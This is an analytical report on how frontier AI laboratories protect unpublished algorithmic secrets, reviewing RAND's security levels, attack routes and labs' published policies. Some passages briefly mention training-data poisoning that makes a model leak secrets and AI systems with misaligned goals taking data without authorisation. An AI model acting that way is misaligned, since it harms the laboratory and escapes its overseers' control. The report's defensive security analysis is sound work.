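# Protecting algorithmic secrets in frontier AI laboratories: which security practices fit and where the gaps are

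## What algorithmic secrets are and how laboratories store and share them

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. It might let a company train a more capable model on the same computers, or run an existing model for less money. The companies with the most to lose are the frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop models at or near the highest level of capability. Their models depend on computing power, data and algorithms. They can buy computing power and much of the data, but the algorithms come largely from their own research. If a laboratory doesn't publish an algorithm, a competitor has to rediscover it, hire someone who knows it, or steal it.

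Laboratories designed much of their security around a different asset, the model's weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in 2024 that they "encode the core capabilities of an AI model". They are stored in one very large set of files. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file".

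Other writers discuss algorithmic secrets alongside model weights. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, names the two as the key assets a laboratory must protect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of each as a separate research question. The most detailed treatment is RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), which uses "insight" for what most others call a secret.

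### What counts as a secret

RAND's researchers sort secrets by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Training secrets concern the design of a model and the long first phase in which it learns from data. One example, now public, is the 2022 "Chinchilla" finding that, with a fixed amount of computing, developers got better results by training a smaller model on more data than was then usual. Post-training secrets concern what developers do to the model afterwards, typically at much lower cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Inference and deployment secrets make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, quick model drafts the next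 stretch of text and the large model checks it, which can take less time than having the large model write every word.

The grouping shows the range of secrets, but it is a poor guide to protecting them. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, appears in RAND's lists as both a training technique and a deployment technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also decline to match particular safeguards to particular groups, because one recipe can exist simultaneously as code, a document and knowledge in its developers' heads, and each form can be stolen in a different way.

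The definition excludes weights, computing hardware and raw datasets. It covers a new method of cleaning data at scale, but not the cleaned data. It also excludes public knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to correct a model's weights, although a company's proprietary implementation of it could still qualify. Knowledge of failed experiments may also qualify. When RAND's team analysed its discussions with experts, it recorded "the importance of knowing what does not work" as part of what makes an idea valuable. A list of failed experiments can save a competitor months of work, but few people would think to protect it.

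### The trail of one training recipe

A hypothetical example shows how far a secret can spread in ordinary work. A researcher suspects that a model learns more from the same amount of computation if the hardest documents come late in training and the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) rises briefly at that point. She explains this to two colleagues over lunch. Three people now know the idea, plus anyone who overheard, and nobody has written it down.

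When a researcher tests an idea on small models, tracking software logs the settings and results of every run, so anyone with access to the project's dashboard can see which settings won. Failed runs stay on record too, because researchers compare new results with old ones. These logs hold valuable know-how. OpenAI (2025) described tools for comparing thousands of runs when it announced that it would buy Neptune, which makes such software. According to TechInformed, OpenAI was already using the software to monitor its GPT-scale training runs. An outside supplier had therefore worked closely on the tools OpenAI's researchers use to see their results.

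The researcher analyzes the logs in a notebook, a file that combines code, charts and comments. At first nobody else sees it. The notebook is the first place where the best-performing settings are recorded together with an explanation of why they worked best, and a copy stays on her laptop after she moves on.

Then she adds working code to the shared repository. Every engineer with read access to that part of the repository can find it, each colleague who downloads the files has a copy, and the version history keeps lines she later deletes. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay by an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to mid-2025, describes one giant repository that held both libraries by Google veterans and throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their doctorates. A lab can restrict access within a single repository, but this kind of disorder makes it hard to say which files contain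 something sensitive. An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may also suggest code that its user has no permission to read.

The recipe needs a larger trial, so she writes a design document to argue for one. It describes the method, the evidence and the failed attempts, and is probably the most useful item a thief could take. Her team, the reviewers and anyone they give access to can read it. The document, its earlier versions and any downloaded copies remain afterwards.

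Internal software may also copy documents without an employee making the copies. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal AI tool that draws on Slack, Google Docs and Notion, the company's chat and document systems. Software copies the documents and their permissions into a searchable store, and a retrieval service applies access controls when an employee asks a question. If the user agrees, the tool can also save corrections to a shared memory. Xu and colleagues mention launches, incidents and internal codenames among the contents, but not training methods, so their account shows how documents multiply without establishing that the store includes training methods. The permissions matter a great deal because if the original document is open to too many people, the tool makes it easier for all of them to find.

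A colleague on the data team now asks in a chat channel how the recipe depends on the mix of documents. The quickest answer is to paste the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which the message lands in a channel that dozens of employees can see, the colleague downloads it to a laptop, and afterwards nobody can work out how many copies exist. An attacker needs only one of those employees' accounts. This is easy to picture at OpenAI. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee's account, describes everything running on Slack and perhaps ten emails in his entire time there. The company did divide Slack into several workspaces with different permissions, but it also grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his first year, which makes it harder for anyone to know who is in a channel. Software now reads some of the messages too. Greg Brockman,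 OpenAI's president, wrote in a remark reproduced by Willison (2026) that many people there connect their ChatGPT to Slack.

For the leadership meeting, the researcher summarizes the recipe in four slides. Executives, their staff and anyone else with a view of the screen see them. Afterwards, there is the slide file and perhaps a recording or a photo on somebody's phone. Summarizing the recipe is itself a risk, because she has already separated the main idea from the less important details.

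Once leadership approves the recipe, engineers write it into the configuration for a full-scale training run. This exposes it to people who had no part in the research. The former OpenAI engineer likens a big run to a giant distributed-systems project, and the people who debug it need to see its settings. The configuration stays in the system so that the team can repeat or resume the run. It contains the exact numbers but not the reasons for them.

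A year later, one of the three people from the lunch leaves for a competitor. The laboratory can take back his laptop and close his accounts, but it can't take back his tacit knowledge. This is know-how he may never have written down, such as which settings were fragile, which warning signs to ignore, and which tempting variation wasted six weeks. Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people change companies all the time and bring secrets with them. They may do so in good faith, because former employees might not recognise that what they know is proprietary, as RAND's researchers point out.

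Everyone in this story followed the rules and worked as usual. Each copy existed because somebody needed the recipe to do a job, which is the basic difficulty in reducing the number of copies.

### What makes a secret hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how exposed a secret is. The most obvious is size. One person can memorize a tuning trick of a few sentences and leave with it, but a thief has to copy and move a custom training system, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The number of people with access also matters because an adversary can hack, bribe, befriend or overhear any of them. For the invented recipe, that number grew from three to perhaps several hundred.

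How a secret is stored determines how it can be stolen. A thief would break into a server to get code, photograph a whiteboard, or use elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of a researcher through seemingly innocent conversation. Internal safeguards can do little about the remaining property, visibility from outside. Benchmark results, outputs and response times can all give hints about a model's design. Once a product visibly reasons through a problem before answering, competitors know that the approach works, even if they still have to find out how to train it. The invented recipe is safer in this respect because it changes how the model learned and leaves no obvious mark on what the model writes.

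A secret's value to a thief depends partly on its transferability, meaning how easily the technique carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. It also depends on the secret's shelf life, which ends when something better replaces the technique or other people discover it independently. That may take weeks or years, and a laboratory often cannot know in advance how long.

RAND's team sees no strong correlation between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. The team based this judgement on examples and on what experts said at a workshop, and did not try to measure the damage from particular thefts. Its reasoning is still persuasive. A person can often explain a technique that works in almost any model without referring to a particular company's code, and such explanations tend to be short. The standard example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind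 most current language models. It transformed the field, and workshop participants thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other valuable secrets, such as sprawling engineering systems, are surely hard to steal, so a laboratory cannot tell from a secret's importance how difficult it will be to protect.

The size of model weights gives them some protection. A laboratory can set an egress limit, a cap on how much data leaves a protected network in a given time, so that a thief needs far longer to extract such a large file. No practical limit would stop an algorithmic secret that can be described in a paragraph.

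### Stealing a secret and stealing a model

A thief who obtains a model's weights can run or adapt the model at once, without doing any research. An algorithmic secret does not give the thief a working model, but it may improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A competitor who had learned the method before its publication could have made each of its own language models markedly more usable.

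A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to anyone without the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, though they could sell it to someone who has all three. Many post-training and inference techniques require much less, because a small team could apply them to a model whose weights are already public.

Figures for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which the RAND researchers discuss, give a rough idea of how much a good recipe might save. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial experiments. Outside analysts estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware presumably served many purposes, so the difference between the figures does not measure what a recipe saves. Still, the final run can be a small part of what a laboratory spends, and someone who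 already has the recipe can skip many of the experiments that led to it.

Someone who steals a model's weights can learn some of the techniques used to make them, so RAND's researchers treat protecting weights as a starting point for protecting secrets and add further measures.

### Three families of practice

This report is about confidentiality, which means keeping secrets from people who should not have them. An intruder could also sabotage the recipe, for example by changing a setting so that an expensive training run fails. That danger is real, but it has its own defences and is outside the scope of this report.

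Information security, which most companies already know, protects machines, accounts, networks and files. Its measures include encryption, login rules and data-loss prevention, which is software that detects sensitive material leaving approved systems and can block it. In the invented case, it would protect the logs, the repository, the documents and the chat. It does much less to stop someone who is authorized to open a file from describing its contents to a friend.

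Personnel security includes screening new staff, training them to recognise elicitation, watching for insiders (employees, contractors or others with legitimate access who could take or leak secrets) and managing departures. These are almost the only practices that help protect secrets former employees remember. Even they rely on persuasion and legal obligation, because nobody can erase what a person knows.

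Compartmentalisation divides secrets into groups, each with its own list of authorised people and its own barriers. It builds on need-to-know, the rule that people receive only the information their work requires. Under that rule, the colleague on the data team would have received only the short summary she needed of how the recipe responds to different mixes of documents, and the full text would never have reached the channel. The other two families have less to protect when there are fewer copies and fewer people know the secrets.

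Brundage warns that compartments put fewer eyes on each problem and may slow research. The former OpenAI engineer recalls that the best research managers he saw could "connect the dots between many different research efforts" and combine them in a bigger training run. Managers need access to those efforts to do this, so laboratories might find compartments especially limiting.

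## What protection would require, according to expert assessment

In the example of the training recipe, the secret spread from three people to perhaps several hundred through ordinary work. How much protection the laboratory needs depends on who is after the recipe, because measures that stop a hobbyist will hardly slow a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore ask what security a laboratory would probably need to protect a given secret from a given class of attacker. They leave it to laboratories to decide which secrets are worth the expense.

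*Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024, listed ways to steal a model's weights, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and proposed five levels of security to match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues modelled their study on it, keeping the five classes of attacker but reworking the lists of attacks and defences for secrets that someone can memorise and take out of the building.

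### How RAND collected the judgements

Twenty experts, most of them security specialists, took part. Two weeks before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, they received worksheets asking which attacks were feasible and which safeguards would work. Ten attended the workshop, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched published work and past cases of espionage for further routes of attack. They later collected comments on a draft from participants and from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which some leading AI companies coordinate.

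For each route of attack, experts answered yes or no to two questions: whether the attack was feasible and whether a laboratory could counter it. The researchers pooled the answers and converted them to ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. They then calculated "gap scores", which compare the experts' view of an attacker's capability with their view of the strength of the proposed defences. The researchers treated a large gap as a sign that a security level was too weak or too strong, and adjusted the level.

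The study does not explain how it converted yes-or-no answers into scores, but such scores can only reflect how many experts thought an attack was possible, not how easy or common they thought it was. The gap scores compare attackers with the measures RAND was proposing, not with any laboratory's actual security. A small gap at level 3 therefore means that the experts thought level 3 would work, but it doesn't show whether any company has reached it.

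Readers can't check the scores either. Chapter 4 refers them to Appendix D for the full results, but Appendix D is about compartmentalisation, and the scores don't appear anywhere else in the study. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts put one threat ahead of another by a wide margin or by a single vote. They have to rely on the researchers' description of the results, though they can judge the researchers' reasoning for themselves.

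### Forty-four routes to a secret

The researchers list 44 routes of attack in nine categories. Four of the categories would be familiar to any company's security team: running unauthorised code on its machines, abusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten copy of a file. The other five cover human intelligence (influencing people, as spies do), unusual access to data or networks, physical access to machines, supply chains, and weaknesses particular to AI systems. Real attackers usually combine several routes.

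Thirty-eight routes come from the 2024 study of weights, some with substantial changes. The six new ones are:

- elicitation
- risks from former employees
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance devices inside a building
- shoulder surfing, which means reading a screen or document over somebody's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach

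For the first five, an attacker doesn't need to copy a file, because somebody hears, sees or remembers the secret. This is the main reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat surveillance as a high priority for secrets, whereas for weights it had mattered only as one step in a more complicated theft.

They also cite experiments, published in 2016, in which security testers at 46 companies in eight countries tried to collect sensitive information just by looking. The testers succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. These results show how exposed ordinary offices were a decade ago, but not how often a glance at a screen would reveal a training method in enough detail for anyone to use it.

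The experts judged several routes feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000: exposed credentials, badly configured systems, social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attacker), former employees, and compromised outside software, especially the open-source components on which most AI development relies. According to the RAND researchers, these routes succeed mainly because of the defender's failures. If a laboratory has left a database open to the internet, an attacker needs very little skill to get in. Few amateurs could tamper with hardware before delivery, because that takes manufacturing contacts or a long-term presence.

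Human contact worried the experts most. The category includes bribery, extortion, seduction, and placing a trained agent in a job at the laboratory, but much of the concern was about the way employees give information away, often without noticing, in casual conversation, in conference talks, and at social events. Researchers value openness, so a stranger's technical question sounds like ordinary professional interest. Researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret, and people are less careful over dinner. The community of frontier researchers is also fairly small, which makes it easier for an intelligence service to find the right people at the right events.

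The routes also include AI tools, such as coding assistants like the one in the recipe example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues analysed the workshop using a coding scheme that included AI systems that take data without authorisation because their goals have gone wrong, and attacks involving autonomous agents. Surprisingly, neither became a route of its own among the 44. The researchers warn that the list is incomplete, and a laboratory whose agents can read its code and documents would want to add both.

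### Five classes of attacker

In its 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the number of people, the time and the money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
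| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states value most |

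RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures overlap only in part. An insider may have no hacking skills and almost no budget, but already has access to the secret. A laboratory could therefore spend a level 3 budget entirely on its networks and remain exposed to its own staff, which would be a serious mistake for secrets that fit in a person's memory.

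RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a laboratory could face one without being a state's highest priority.

The budgets may understate what attackers can do today. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes AI tools that speed up the search for software flaws and allow social engineering on a larger scale. If these tools work as described, an attacker with $10,000 can now attempt attacks that would have cost much more in 2024, so a laboratory that plans for a certain class of attacker should prepare for attacks somewhat stronger than that class's budget suggests.

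### Five levels of protection

The matching defences are insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each of which should stop the class of attacker with the same number. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, plus the measures that the 2024 study proposed for weights at that level. RAND expects the first four levels to "likely" stop all or most of the operations in question, but says only that somebody "could plausibly" claim the same of the fifth.

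The table sorts a selection of the measures into the three families of practice, with physical security under information security.

| Level | Information security | Personnel security | Compartmentalisation | Cost to daily work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection on networks and key devices; no public access to internal test models | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover algorithmic secrets | None | Minimal |
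| ISL2 | Disk encryption; access by role; central management of phones and laptops; a ban on insecure channels | Security training; formal exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers | Informal need-to-know, at managers' discretion | Low |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; data-loss prevention; a segmented network; no personal devices or USB drives; audits of outside software | Background screening; software that flags unusual behaviour; spot checks | Named compartments with access lists, codewords and their own confidentiality agreements; monitoring of transfers | Noticeable |
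| ISL4 | Air-gapped systems (cut off from the internet) for highly sensitive work; no Wi-Fi in secure facilities; shielded and soundproof rooms; no external AI coding assistants | Travel approval; disclosure of relationships that could create pressure; review of publications; searches on leaving secure areas | Separate encryption keys; two-person access to the most sensitive secrets; tracking of copies | Severe; likely to change how the organisation works |
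| ISL5 | Isolated facilities built to the standard for secret intelligence; mathematically verified system software | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work on secrets; tighter travel limits; possibly housing on site | Nobody in more than one top compartment; transfers by hand; separate suppliers | Extreme; no exceptions even when systems fail |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, which a company could adopt without much disruption. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at ISL3. Researchers can't use their own laptops for research or copy text into unapproved applications, and software compares their behaviour with their usual patterns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this achievable because defence contractors and companies in other sensitive industries already work under similar rules.

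ISL4 is a much larger step. The security team monitors building entries, travel, and the content of communications for signs of an insider. It may plant slightly altered versions of a recipe so a leaked copy reveals its source. Staff can work remotely only from a few approved locations, and someone reviews any of their papers and social media posts that might touch on a sensitive subject. For the most important systems, the laboratory stops trusting ordinary hardware and requires independent checks of its supply chain.

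At ISL5, only people within one national clearance system, such as cleared US persons, can access the most sensitive secrets, which are not routinely shared with foreign nationals. In a laboratory with an international research staff, this rule could exclude some of the people who developed those secrets.

Secure buildings, clearance programmes and supply-chain checks can take years to set up, so the RAND team advises laboratories that might eventually need the top security levels to start planning early. Gekker and colleagues roughly estimate that private investment could get laboratories to level 3 of the 2024 study in about a year and to level 4 in two to three years, while level 5 would take at least five years and need government support. They don't say how they arrived at these figures, which are for the levels that protect weights. The levels for secrets include the same measures and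 add more, so the figures are best read as minimums for protecting secrets.

The measures don't match the experts' main worry very well. Of the 37 measures in RAND's overview of what ISL3 adds, only three come under insider threats and personnel security. The count doesn't measure how strong they are, and some of the others, such as confidentiality agreements for each compartment, also concern people. But RAND doesn't restrict where staff may discuss secrets until ISL4, which confines conversations about extremely sensitive secrets to soundproofed rooms. ISL5 bans all discussion of secrets outside approved secure areas. Below ISL4, the defence against careless talk is mainly training and signed promises. There may be no better option, but a laboratory at ISL3 would protect its documents far better than its conversations.

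The lowest level of the scale, ISL1, has a similar weakness in how it handles former employees. The experts thought that even the least capable class of attacker could exploit them. ISL1 is meant to stop that class, but its main defence is a confidentiality agreement, and formal exit procedures begin only at ISL2.

### One question about a recipe, at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalisation with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Dr Chen, who works on the data preparation team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so that she can decide what to collect next. She asks a colleague on the training team.

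At a company with no compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a shared chat channel, and an attacker who takes over Dr Chen's account gets everything.

At ISL1, the company has stronger logins and a managed chat system that records messages. Any employee can still open any team's repository, so Dr Chen looks up the recipe herself, and an attacker in her account can do the same. Her account is harder to take over than before, but an attacker who gets in can steal just as much.

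Under ISL2, she has no access to the training team's repository, so her manager speaks to that team's leader, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The attacker now gets the summary and her own team's files, but not the recipe. This protection depends on a manager working out what she needs and sending only that, because no software enforces it.

At ISL3, each team's secrets belong to a compartment with a codeword. Someone cleared for the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. The attacker gets much the same material as at ISL2, but an attacker who used her account to ask one compartment after another for information would leave an obvious pattern.

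At ISL4, two people must approve the request. The summary carries a marker that identifies its recipient if the copy turns up elsewhere, and software tracks any document that Dr Chen derives from it. The two compartments use separate encryption keys, so even an attacker who controls every server in Dr Chen's compartment can't read the training team's files.

At ISL5, the teams work in separate, isolated buildings, and Dr Chen doesn't know who works in the other one. Her request goes through an administrative office. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it across on removable media under a two-person rule. An outsider would struggle to reach her account. Because no digital path connects the compartments, anyone who wanted the recipe would need a separate operation against the training team, such as recruiting one of its members.

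At the top two levels, an attacker who controls Dr Chen's whole environment can still obtain the summary in her files, which she needs to do her job. RAND's researchers therefore go slightly too far when they write that such an attacker learns nothing about the recipe. The largest reduction in what a thief obtains comes between ISL1 and ISL2, when a manager sends a summary in place of the full document. The higher levels make this restriction harder to evade and violations easier to detect.

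The example also favours compartments in two ways. First, Dr Chen's question has a short answer that reveals little, whereas somebody trying to combine the recipe with a new model design might need most of the details. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling the ISL5 rule against working in several compartments particularly hard for AI research. Second, the attacker chooses the wrong account. Compartments limit how much one theft can take, but some people still know all of each secret. At ISL2 or ISL3, the account of somebody on the training team could still yield the full recipe, although monitoring at ISL3 might catch the thief.

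### Whether laboratories already meet the lower levels

In their conclusion, the RAND researchers infer that many developers have probably already put ISL1 and ISL2 in place, or else should be interested in doing so. The second alternative makes the claim hard to disprove. The researchers base it on the measures' resemblance to ordinary good practice and didn't inspect any company to test it.

Other parts of the study suggest that current practice is closer to ISL1. In the story of Dr Chen, the heading for ISL1 is "Current Best Practice", and at that level every employee can read every secret. The study also describes ISL2 as a real departure from the open sharing of knowledge at many organisations. Both statements are consistent with laboratories having most of ISL2's technical measures, such as encryption and managed devices, but not its need-to-know rule. If so, they lack the one measure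 that kept the recipe out of Dr Chen's account.

A smaller problem for a laboratory assessing itself is that RAND describes ISL2 inconsistently. The overview of ISL2 includes formal lists of who may enter each compartment, but the detailed description relies on managers' judgement alone and introduces the lists only at ISL3. A company with a strong informal culture and no lists would therefore meet ISL2 under the detailed description but not under the overview.

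### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts generally agreed that protecting secrets requires fairly sophisticated compartments, and they overwhelmingly saw insiders and human intelligence operations as primary risks. They also largely agreed on what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2.

The experts split by profession on physical security. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, specially shielded facilities and protection against stray electronic signals were necessary or worth the money. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered such measures essential against a state. People from intelligence agencies may have seen these attacks succeed, while people from companies probably have a better idea of what else the same money would buy. A panel's average on this question therefore depends heavily on who its members are. A laboratory mainly concerned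 about criminals and competitors could reasonably leave these measures until later, because most of them first appear in the scheme at ISL4.

The other dispute was about productivity. Experts on both sides mostly accepted that strict measures were needed for strong security and would be very disruptive. They disagreed on whether the protection was worth the disruption in a particular organisation. That depends on what the secrets are worth, how long they stay valuable and how much the measures would slow research. RAND doesn't estimate any of these for the companies it has in mind.

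The study's ratings of threats deserve more weight than its descriptions of how the measures would burden daily work, because most of the panel were security specialists. RAND lists four participants under security engineering, four under security leadership, three each under human intelligence attacks and hardware security, and one each under AI research and AI safety. Some participants had more than one area of expertise, so a few others may have done research, but the published figures add up to exactly twenty and include only one researcher. Security specialists can judge whether a travel rule would hinder a spy, but they are less well placed to estimate how many weeks a compartment would add to a research project or how many researchers would resign over it.

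### How personnel vetting ranked across AI security

Gekker and colleagues asked, much more broadly, which projects would do most for AI security as a whole. Their ranking gives some idea of how much priority experts give to protecting secrets compared with other needs.

They started with five interviews, from which they drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas, and the researchers merged duplicates until 68 projects remained. Each expert rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. They combined the results in a formula:

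cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part of the formula accounts for crowding. If three groups already work on a problem, it credits a fourth with a quarter of the value.

The personnel vetting proposal is for government-supported background checks on staff with access to sensitive AI systems. It ranked eleventh for cost-effectiveness, but the published top ten places it tenth because that list omits a higher-ranked project on auditing AI companies. It did not reach the top ten for importance.

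These positions are fragile. Before averaging, the researchers converted the importance ratings so that a 5 counted as 100 points, a 4 as 10 and a 3 as 1. Vetting averaged 24.2 points, and the project in tenth place for importance averaged 35.2. At most fourteen people rated vetting, so two more top ratings would have lifted it above that project. The experts also disagreed more about vetting than about the average project. The ranking shows at most that vetting had substantial support and some strong doubters.

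Vetting would also address only part of the danger. Commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment. A government clearance also examines finances, foreign contacts and travel, among other things, which might identify somebody open to bribery or pressure. But it would do little about a loyal researcher who says too much at a conference. Gekker and colleagues propose adding continued monitoring and regular training, which address that problem more directly.

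None of the final eighteen priorities is specifically about algorithmic secrets. One is a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights, and another is confidential computing, which protects weights, code and data while a computer is using them. Either could help protect a secret that exists as software, but neither would protect a design document on a laptop or an idea in somebody's head. The section on vetting does list "novel algorithmic techniques" among the things that screened employees might handle.

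The ranking doesn't show whether the experts considered algorithmic secrets and rejected them, because Gekker and colleagues print scores for only 20 of the 68 projects. A proposal on secrets may have scored badly, or nobody may have made one. The ranking is also not a fully independent check on the RAND study, because Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and Sella Nevo are authors of both. Several of the other authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories. They disclose that some of the recommendations could expand its market, and independent reviewers examined the paper with that conflict in mind. The conflict is a greater concern for the priorities on testing and auditing than for the low profile of algorithmic secrets, because Irregular had no obvious reason to play secrets down.

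## What laboratories' published policies and the law cover

RAND's researchers didn't inspect any company, but outsiders can learn a little from companies' public commitments, both voluntary and legally required. Nearly all of these commitments concern model weights. Some of the measures would also protect algorithmic secrets, mostly because the secrets are on the same machines as the weights.

### What the companies promise to protect

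The most detailed of these policies is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in early December. The policy pairs levels of model capability with safeguards. For example, once a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to make a strong case that stealing the weights would not make small groups much more dangerous. For more capable models, it recommends security roughly in line with level 4 of RAND's 2024 scale for protecting weights, a level meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it can't commit to following it alone.

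A policy about catastrophic harm has some reason to leave out algorithmic secrets, because a stolen method does no damage until somebody trains a model with it. That reason is weaker at Anthropic's highest threshold, where AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic worries that such fast progress could upset the balance of power between states. A state that stole the methods behind that progress would share in it, yet the recommended defence against spies still concerns the weights.

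In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop, removing sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The standard is one of the safeguards that Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve. Anthropic argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so they made little difference to the overall risk. That may be right for a model, which is an enormous file behind several layers of security, but the argument doesn't apply to secrets that an employee can memorise.

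One of Anthropic's plans comes closer to covering secrets. As AI takes over more of its research, the company wants to collect logs of all critical development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Such logs could show that an engineer had opened forty design documents in the week before resigning. They would also concentrate much valuable know-how, so they would need strong protection themselves. Anthropic describes public security goals of this kind as "not hard commitments".

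The July revision contains a small example of need-to-know access. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports on its models. It used to promise the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic said some information might be sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. It also reserves the right to remove training methods and trade secrets from the public version. Anthropic therefore treats its techniques as worth hiding, but it has made no matching public commitment to defend them against theft.

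In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". He added that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. What a company spends is often better evidence of its priorities than a policy document. Anthropic accepted a costly delay in a race that Amodei measures in months, and the asset he named was again the weights.

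The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators could widen access to secrets. Amodei had earlier described them as having access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could make the company's safety claims much easier to check, but they are outsiders who may see design documents and internal discussions, so a laboratory would need to decide which secrets they can open and what happens when they leave.

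OpenAI's published security commitments are shorter. OpenAI (2026) released its framework for meeting new AI laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. It lists "model weights, training data, and customer data" as critical assets, but the word "including" before the list leaves room for others. The controls for unreleased weights are encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, and detailed logs. OpenAI also screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. These personnel measures could help protect algorithmic secrets too, since they apply to people rather than to particular files. The framework has no equivalent of RAND's attacker classes, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI means to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

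The 2025 frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contain less about security, though companies revise such documents often. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 ties dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels for model weights. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 restricts access to high-risk models and calls for protection against hacking. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 uses the broadest term, "critical model information", but doesn't define it. The term could include a training method.

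| Company and edition | Asset named | Attacker to stop | Controls described | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Weights | Individuals and small teams; roughly RAND's level 4 as an industry recommendation for stronger models | ASL-3 protections; planned logging of all critical development work | Yearly review of procedure; outside reviewers for some Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Weights, training data, customer data | Insiders among others; no class of attacker | Encryption, approval by several people, logging, staff screening, restricted egress | SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 |
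| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weights | Depends on capability; RAND's levels 2 to 4 | A target level, with few individual controls | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model | Hackers; no class of attacker | Access for a small team; protection against hacking and copying | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | "Critical model information" | Motivated non-state actors | Security standards; measures against copying the model's reasoning on a large scale | Not specified |

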